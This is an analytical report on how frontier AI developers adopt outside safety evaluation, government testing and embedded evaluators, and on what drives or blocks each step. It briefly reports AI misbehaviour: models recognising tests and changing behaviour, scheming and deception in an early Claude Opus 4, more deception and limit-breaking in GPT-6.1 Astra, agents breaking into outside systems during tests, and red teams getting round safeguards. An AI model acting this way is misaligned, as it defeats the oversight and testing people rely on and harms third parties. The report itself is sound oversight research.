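| Developer | Expert red-teaming | Outside evaluation before release | Government testing | Company-wide risk assessment |
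|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Reported by 2024 | From 2024, testers unnamed; Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis in 2026 | UK AISI, in one case only after release; CAISI agreement, May 2026 | METR, February–March 2026 |
| Meta | Reported by 2024 | Not disclosed for Llama 4 (2025); Apollo, Irregular and others in 2026 | Not disclosed | METR, February–March 2026 |
| xAI | Not disclosed | Not done (July 2025 answer); testers unnamed for Grok 4; not disclosed for Grok 4.1 | CAISI agreement, May 2026 | Not disclosed |
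| Microsoft | Capacity described by 2024, use not disclosed | Not disclosed | CAISI agreement, May 2026 | Not disclosed |
| Amazon | Reported by 2024, without results | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Pilot with METR, date and scope not disclosed |
| Z.ai | Not disclosed | Not done (2026 answer) | CAICT, 2025 | Not disclosed |
| DeepSeek | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
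| Alibaba | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The entry for Amazon is based on one sentence on METR's website, which lists the company among past partners in piloting "frontier risk assessments". The last column marks several companies as "not disclosed" because participants in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* could leave without announcement.

None of these eight developers appears to have announced embedded evaluators, but Google, Meta and xAI promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator when they signed the White House accord in September 2026.

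Their safety frameworks create little pressure to do more. The index's reviewers found no external audit mechanism in the frameworks of Google DeepMind and xAI, and the index recommends that Meta establish one. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba have not published frameworks.

### Google DeepMind and Meta name their testers

According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind described its outside testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro only as civil society and commercial organisations. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it told the institute the names of three testers, who covered weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of human control and manipulation. Google DeepMind protects evaluators' test questions by keeping no record of their inputs and outputs unless they agree to share them. But it publishes only high-level summaries of the findings and has the final say over the text.

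Meta changed faster. The institute found no mention of outside pre-release testing for Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025. A year later, Meta listed eight organisations that had tested Muse Spark before its release.

That list overstates how much independent testing took place. Four of the eight, including SecureBio and Faculty, supported Meta's work on biological risks, for example by helping to design experiments and interpret the results. Meta has owned a large stake in another, Scale AI, since 2025, although the survey asked about organisations without financial ties. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* describes Meta's use of PropensityBench, which university researchers developed with Scale AI. Meta's own scientists ran that test, so it was not external evaluation.

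Some of the outside work produced uncomfortable results. Apollo Research found that Muse Spark showed signs of recognising tests more often than any model it had examined before. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* includes this finding in its opening summary. Meta investigated and found evidence that this awareness had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities or the decision to launch. An external red team also found a few ways around the safeguards, and Meta fixed most of them before release.

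Meta reported doing better than OpenAI in one respect, the timing of outside tests. It told the institute that outsiders had finished testing before the model was broadly used inside the company, whereas OpenAI said its outside tests ended after its model was in broad internal use. METR had warned about this gap in 2025.

It is too early to say whether Meta will keep this up. Outside red-teamers also attacked the next version, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). In October, however, Meta released Muse Wonder with a model card and promised that a full report with additional safety evaluations would follow "soon", according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026).

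### DeepSeek and testing without permission

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes its models' weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found that the system card for V3.2, released in December 2025, mentioned no pre-release safety tests by DeepSeek or outsiders. The company may have run tests without publishing the results. The Future of Life Institute also found no public mention of outside pre-release testing for V4.

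Outsiders can test a model after its release without the developer's invitation. CAISI tested DeepSeek models in 2025, and even competitors can do so. Meta, for example, compared Muse Spark with DeepSeek V3 and two other Chinese open-weight models on social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up information or access. Muse Spark scored 57.3 and DeepSeek V3 scored 41.2. Meta used open-weight models because closed ones refused too many requests.

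This kind of testing can be deeper than any in the survey, because evaluators have full white-box access, can take as long as they like, and have no agreement with DeepSeek that restricts what they publish. But they know only what DeepSeek has published about its training data and its own test results, and they cannot see how it uses its models internally.

Simpler tests need only public access to a model. Stanford University's HELM Safety benchmark, which measures how well models avoid harmful answers, has scores for DeepSeek V4 and for closed models such as GPT-5.5. The index lists Muse Spark's score as "not available", probably because Meta at first offered API access only to selected users. For a few months, uninvited outsiders could therefore examine DeepSeek's model more easily than Meta's, even though Meta had named eight outside organisations.

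DeepSeek has made outside scrutiny possible, but it has not adopted any of the arrangements in the table. It has not agreed to answer evaluators' questions, respond to their findings or wait for those findings before release. Waiting matters most, because the developer of a closed model can still add a filter if an evaluator finds a danger after release, whereas DeepSeek cannot recall copied weights, and users can easily remove the safeguards. Testing before release is therefore especially valuable for open-weight models, and METR's advice to OpenAI on gpt-oss suggests that outside scrutiny of such models is feasible.

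DeepSeek's lag behind the frontier weakens the case for external testing of its models but does not remove it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that V4 is, by DeepSeek's own account, three to six months behind the leading models, so outsiders have probably already tested models of similar ability. Transformer also thought V3.2 unlikely to be dangerous. But developers judged many of the earlier models of similar ability to V4 safe to release partly because they could filter requests and ban abusive accounts, and neither safeguard works on a copy of V4 running on someone else's computer.

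Meta's history suggests that closing a model's weights may encourage a developer to invite outside testers. Meta began naming outside testers to the institute when it released Muse Spark, which, as The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* notes, was its first model without open weights. Once outsiders can no longer check a model for themselves, a company has more reason to offer them another way to examine it. However, Muse Spark was also much more capable than Llama 4, and by then California law required large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators had been involved. Any of these changes could explain why Meta began naming outside testers.

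### Whether followers repeat the leaders' order

Google DeepMind comes closest to adopting the arrangements in the order they first appeared. By 2024 it had reported red-teaming and tests by unnamed outsiders, and in 2026 it joined METR's company-wide assessment.

Meta seems to have taken the last two steps almost together. METR's assessment period ended before Meta released Muse Spark. Around the time of the release, the security company Irregular announced in *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that it had "started working with Meta". Some evaluators must have tested Muse Spark before its release, possibly before METR began, so it is unclear whether Meta skipped a step. At most, Meta did in a few months what took OpenAI and Anthropic three years, counting from METR's first tests of their models in early 2023.

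xAI and Microsoft took a different route. Both agreed to let CAISI test their models without, as far as the public record shows, ever having named a private organisation that evaluated them before release. The only tester Z.ai has named also belongs to a government. For these companies, a state's request may matter more than the example of OpenAI or Anthropic.

Late adopters can move quickly partly because they can hire evaluators who gained their experience elsewhere. Apollo had been testing OpenAI's models since 2024, so Meta did not have to wait for Apollo to develop its methods. Meta's deeper arrangements may have depended on earlier, lighter ones, but some of those were at OpenAI and Anthropic. This gives the premise of Dependence some support for the industry as a whole, but not for individual companies.

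Relying on the same evaluators also exposes several developers to the same mistakes. In August 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an outside company's systems after the evaluator Irregular misconfigured a hacking test, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026). An OpenAI model had attacked a real website after Irregular made a similar error.

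Newcomers may also have to compete for evaluators' time. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR had chosen not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because METR lacked capacity and partly because it was already working with OpenAI on a broader assessment.

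## Do the arrangements form stages? The argument and its rivals

The claim that the arrangements form stages assumes that the list of arrangements grows and that developers adopt them in order of depth, need the earlier ones to reach the later ones, keep those they adopt, and pass the same sequence on to their competitors. The record supports some of these premises much better than others.

### The four premises against the record

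The arrangements look most like successive stages when compared over long intervals. For example, METR's embedded team at Anthropic in October 2026 had more access, information, time and freedom to publish than the experts who tested GPT-4 in 2022.

Audits fit the order worst. Anthropic got its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate months before METR reviewed its first sabotage report, although people tend to place audits last, as the heaviest commitment. The Illinois audits of 2028 will come after embedded assessment, but the law does not expressly entitle auditors to test models or question staff. A legal duty makes an arrangement harder to drop without making it any deeper. Amodei lists embedded evaluators as the first of three steps towards slowing AI down, but he writes that the steps need not come strictly in order.

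The best evidence for Dependence is the series of reviews and tests that METR carried out at Anthropic before it became an embedded evaluator. SecureBio may be following the same path. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report before starting on the August report, according to Reuters.

The main counterexample is Faculty, which had no comparable public record when Anthropic named it as an embedded evaluator. But The Indian Express reports that Anthropic was then still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. A track record may therefore matter more for getting deep access than for getting an invitation. Microsoft and xAI are also counterexamples, because they agreed to government testing without ever having named a private evaluator.

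People, methods and trust carried over from one arrangement to the next, but contract terms often did not. METR had tested OpenAI's models since 2023 and still had to negotiate the scope of each new assessment. The evidence fits a weak version of Dependence, in which earlier work makes later work easier. A legislator arguing to postpone compulsory audits would need the strong version, in which later work is impossible without the earlier work. So far, no clear case supports the strong version.

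Retention has the most mixed record. CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived a change of administration, but METR published no evaluations between March 2023 and August 2024. In October 2026, METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report with less information than it had received a year earlier.

Anthropic has changed written commitments in its safety framework. In 2023 the company committed to defining its fourth safety level by the time it had a model at the third. By the time it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, it had changed that commitment, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated. Anthropic later pointed out that the framework did define ability thresholds for the fourth level, though it lacked the detailed warning tests originally promised. Version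 3 went further and dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. In a reply that thezvi reproduces, Amodei defends this change as necessary for flexibility.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that such revisions are how companies learn. He compares early commitments to a minimum viable product, a rough first version released to find out what is wrong with it. He suggests that critics should focus less on a lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions they have listed. That is a fair standard for a young field, but a revision can also demand less of the company. To tell whether a revision reflects learning or a weaker commitment, one has to compare what outsiders received before and after it.

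The number of companies involved is weak evidence that the practice spread from a pioneer to imitators. Four let METR assess their internal models in early 2026, and six signed the White House accord, but those six signed the same document on the same day rather than following one another. Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, notes that researchers have often confused the spread of a practice with the similarity it can produce. Public support is even weaker evidence. After Amodei's September essay, Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Neither company appears to have announced embedded evaluators since.

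### What came just before each step

The September pledges show how many possible causes a single step can have. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 9 September, saying that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that Anthropic had just disclosed another case of a model hacking into outside systems, and that a growing number of US lawmakers wanted new rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public.

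| Step | What came just before | Explanations that fit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI invites experts to test DALL-E 2, February 2022 | Preparation for release | Need for expertise |
| ARC Evals tests GPT-4, by early 2023 | Experts begin red-teaming GPT-4 | Need for expertise; learning |
| Seven companies promise outside red-teaming, July 2023 | OpenAI's work with experts on GPT-4 | Government pressure; learning |
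| Anthropic and OpenAI agree to US government testing, August 2024 | Seoul commitments; California's legislature passes SB 1047 the same month | Government pressure; expected law |
| METR reviews Anthropic's sabotage report, August 2025 | METR uses a similar checklist for GPT-5; EU Code of Practice appears | Learning; expected law |
| METR spends three weeks inside Anthropic, by March 2026 | METR reviews the risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Learning and trust |
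| METR and Redwood Research investigate at OpenAI, July 2026 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Accident; trust |
| Amodei and Altman promise employee-like access, September 2026 | Hugging Face attack; Coxon's resignation; new hacking disclosure; share-sale filings | Accident; staff dissent; expected law; stock-market listing; rivalry |
| METR embeds at Anthropic, October 2026 | White House accord; evaluators' open letter; press reports of a dispute over publication | Trust; reputation; government pressure |
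| OpenAI signs four assessors, November 2026 | White House accord; METR's contract with Anthropic | Government pressure; rivalry |

The middle column can't show which event led to each step, or whether the company would have taken the step anyway. Some steps began before the event that seems to explain them. METR started its study of AI acceleration at Anthropic on 12 August, four weeks before Coxon resigned, so the resignation cannot have prompted the study.

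More capable models could also explain both the steps and the events before them. They can cause worse accidents, alarm staff and attract lawmakers, and they need deeper testing. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers matching the depth of outside assessment to the risk, using more thorough methods for models near a dangerous threshold. If developers do this, scrutiny will deepen as models improve, even if nobody learns anything from the earlier arrangements. The result would look like a series of stages, but a developer that started with a very capable model could go straight to the deepest one.

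Every frontier developer could read about the Hugging Face attack, but apparently only Anthropic and OpenAI went on to embed evaluators, so the attack alone was not enough to make a developer do so. METR had worked briefly inside Anthropic months before the attack, so a short visit did not require such an accident.

### Weighing the explanations

Learning and trust better explain who gets access than when they get it. They account for METR's position at Anthropic and for how quickly METR and Redwood Research could start work at OpenAI in July, but not for why two chief executives made the same promise on the same day in September.

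Rivalry explains that day much better, since Altman's quick reply is what Amodei's "race to the top" predicts. Amodei writes that customers and the press sometimes reward responsible practices, as recruits do, and that the race works best for the leading company, although being ahead also speeds up the whole field. But the evidence about recruits comes from Amodei, whose company benefits. thezvi points out that people who want to work at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, so competitors may get a false idea of what recruits care about. Rivalry also can't explain why the leader acts first.

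Accidents explain the timing better. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it. METR also took on an investigation of Anthropic's own incidents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. By October, Anthropic was discussing evaluation work with Hugging Face. Without the attack, the pledges would probably have come later or been weaker.

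Government pressure grew at the same time. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and that a Senate subcommittee scheduled a hearing on rogue agents. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of the industry. This pressure may explain the form of OpenAI's contracts. The company presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and, as thezvi notes, did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. By contrast, in remarks quoted by The Indian Express, Amodei told companies to set standards voluntarily because laws take too long.

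Staff dissent is harder to separate from management's own views. An open letter in summer 2026 called for the ability to pace frontier AI development. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, its signatories included OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, and Amodei. Coxon's resignation put more pressure on Anthropic, but it came only three days before a long essay that Amodei may already have been writing. Staff influence also has limits, since OpenAI later fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR.

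The planned share sales gave both companies a reason to look responsible. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* includes marketing for Anthropic's listing among the possible readings of Amodei's essay. Investors may like caution. In late November, after the listing, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model, and its shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading is weak evidence, though, and the announcement came with a long essay on other matters. Amodei rightly observes that people can suggest an ulterior motive for any of Anthropic's costly choices. This makes the marketing explanation almost impossible to refute. Insurers could also demand outside checks before covering a developer, but there is little public sign that they have caused any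 of these steps.

The best account combines several causes. Existing relationships largely determined which evaluators got access. The Hugging Face attack and the rivalry between two companies probably determined when the promises came. Concern about secrets did much to limit what the contracts allowed.

### What stops a step

Fear of leaks is the reason companies give most openly. It shaped the ban on model architecture in METR's contract with Anthropic. Some developers' contracts also bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without consent, according to a contract that Reuters saw. Charnock and colleagues think that secure interfaces, temporary accounts and escorts can handle most of the risk. They add that companies often volunteer for outside assessments, which suggests that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks. But this shows only that companies find their present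 arrangements worthwhile, not that they would find deeper ones worthwhile.

Release dates and scarce staff limit the time for testing more than they limit access. More evaluators would help when an organisation such as METR lacks the capacity for a test, but not when a release date cuts the test short. Developers set the release dates and could move them.

Unwelcome findings are the hardest obstacle to document, because a company that fears embarrassment can cite confidentiality. Charnock and colleagues list reputational damage among the risks of deeper access. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public data. The removals may have protected trade secrets, but a change of tone does not, so it is better evidence of concern about reputation. The investigators maintained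 that their main conclusions stayed the same.

Like the causes of a step, the obstacles often appear together. A company that offers four days and a redacted file may be short of time, afraid of leaks or worried about the result. One check is whether the terms improve once the stated obstacle is gone. If a launch deadline was the real obstacle, for example, evaluators should get more time after the launch.

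### Adoption as ceremony

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) offer a less flattering explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argue that organisations adopt the structures society considers proper because this brings them legitimacy and resources, whether or not it improves their work. When these structures conflict with the work, organisations keep the two separate, which they call *decoupling*. Outsiders and staff then assume that everyone is acting in good faith, and nobody checks the work closely.

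They expect this most where results are hard to judge. For example, it is much harder to tell whether a school has educated someone well than to inspect a car. Frontier AI safety is also hard to judge, since even specialists disagree about how to measure whether a model would try to escape human control.

Meyer and Rowan expect organisations to minimise inspection or turn it into a ceremony, because it can expose the gap between their formal structure and their actual work. The theory must be extended to fit AI companies, where being inspected has itself become the respectable thing to do. A company seeking only legitimacy would then invite well-known evaluators and limit what they could find or publish. OpenAI's November contracts partly fit this description. So does its defence that they are only a first phase, because Meyer and Rowan list promises of future reform among the ways organisations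 cope with the gap. They also note the drawback that making such a promise means admitting the present arrangement is inadequate.

Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's SB 53 that is separate from its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and thezvi concludes that a company can submit one document for the law and another "for real". The critic Nathan Calvin describes the legal document as the weaker of the two. If he is right, there is a gap between form and work, but the company's own policy is stricter than the one it wrote for the state.

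Michael Power, in *The Audit Society*, describes a similar pattern on a larger scale. Since the early 1980s, Britain and North America have added medical, environmental, teaching and many other audits to the financial kind. Power traces this growth to political demands, and his subtitle calls the results "rituals of verification". How people use the idea of an audit interests him more than what auditors do. The White House accord fits this analysis because its signatories made the public a reassuring promise of an "auditor or evaluator" without agreeing what either would do.

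But Anthropic let METR publish its view that a chapter of a risk report did not support the chapter's conclusion, and Anthropic fixed some of the weaknesses METR found in the company's monitors. A purely ceremonial inspection would have avoided both. Meyer and Rowan observe that people who commit to a façade often also work to make things function behind it, and they do not equate ceremony with fraud. An arrangement adopted for appearances could therefore become useful if the company's staff and the evaluators took it seriously.

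### When an outside finding changed a decision

The best test of real adoption is whether an outside finding can delay, change or stop a release, because a company that acts on such a finding may lose sales. Launches without delays do not prove that the evaluations were a formality, since the models may have deserved to pass. The informative cases are those in which outsiders report a problem and the company still wants to release the model.

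Outside testers' findings have often led companies to fix problems before a launch, as with OpenAI's biological safeguards for GPT-5 and with Meta's Muse Spark. These fixes show that the companies used the findings, but not that an evaluator could have postponed either launch.

An early version of Claude Opus 4 is a closer case. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo Research advised against deploying this version in 2025 because of how often it schemed and deceived. Anthropic released a later version with changes meant to address the problem. But Anthropic's own staff had already seen much the same behaviour, so the company might have made those changes even without Apollo.

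The Amazon researchers' finding about Fable 5 led to a model being taken off the market, but only because the US government responded with export controls, so the episode is poor evidence that voluntary arrangements can stop a release.

Events at Anthropic in November 2026 came closer to testing a voluntary arrangement. METR warned about the company's threshold for automated research, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 within days. Later that month, Amodei postponed the first stage of training for the next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and promised to extend it if safety progress was too slow. METR's finding may have contributed, but WPXI reports that Amodei attributed the delay to a higher safety standard rather than to any specific incident or concern.

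OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. The model was more deceptive and worse at staying within the limits users set. The decision followed internal tests, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. This is evidence that OpenAI takes its own tests seriously, but it doesn't show what the company would do if only an outsider had found the problem.

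Other cases may be confidential. Developers rarely announce release dates far in advance, so the public may not notice a delay, and an evaluator's contract may forbid disclosing it. A company could make its decisions easier to check by recording its planned release date with the evaluators before testing starts and letting them publish afterwards whether their findings changed it.
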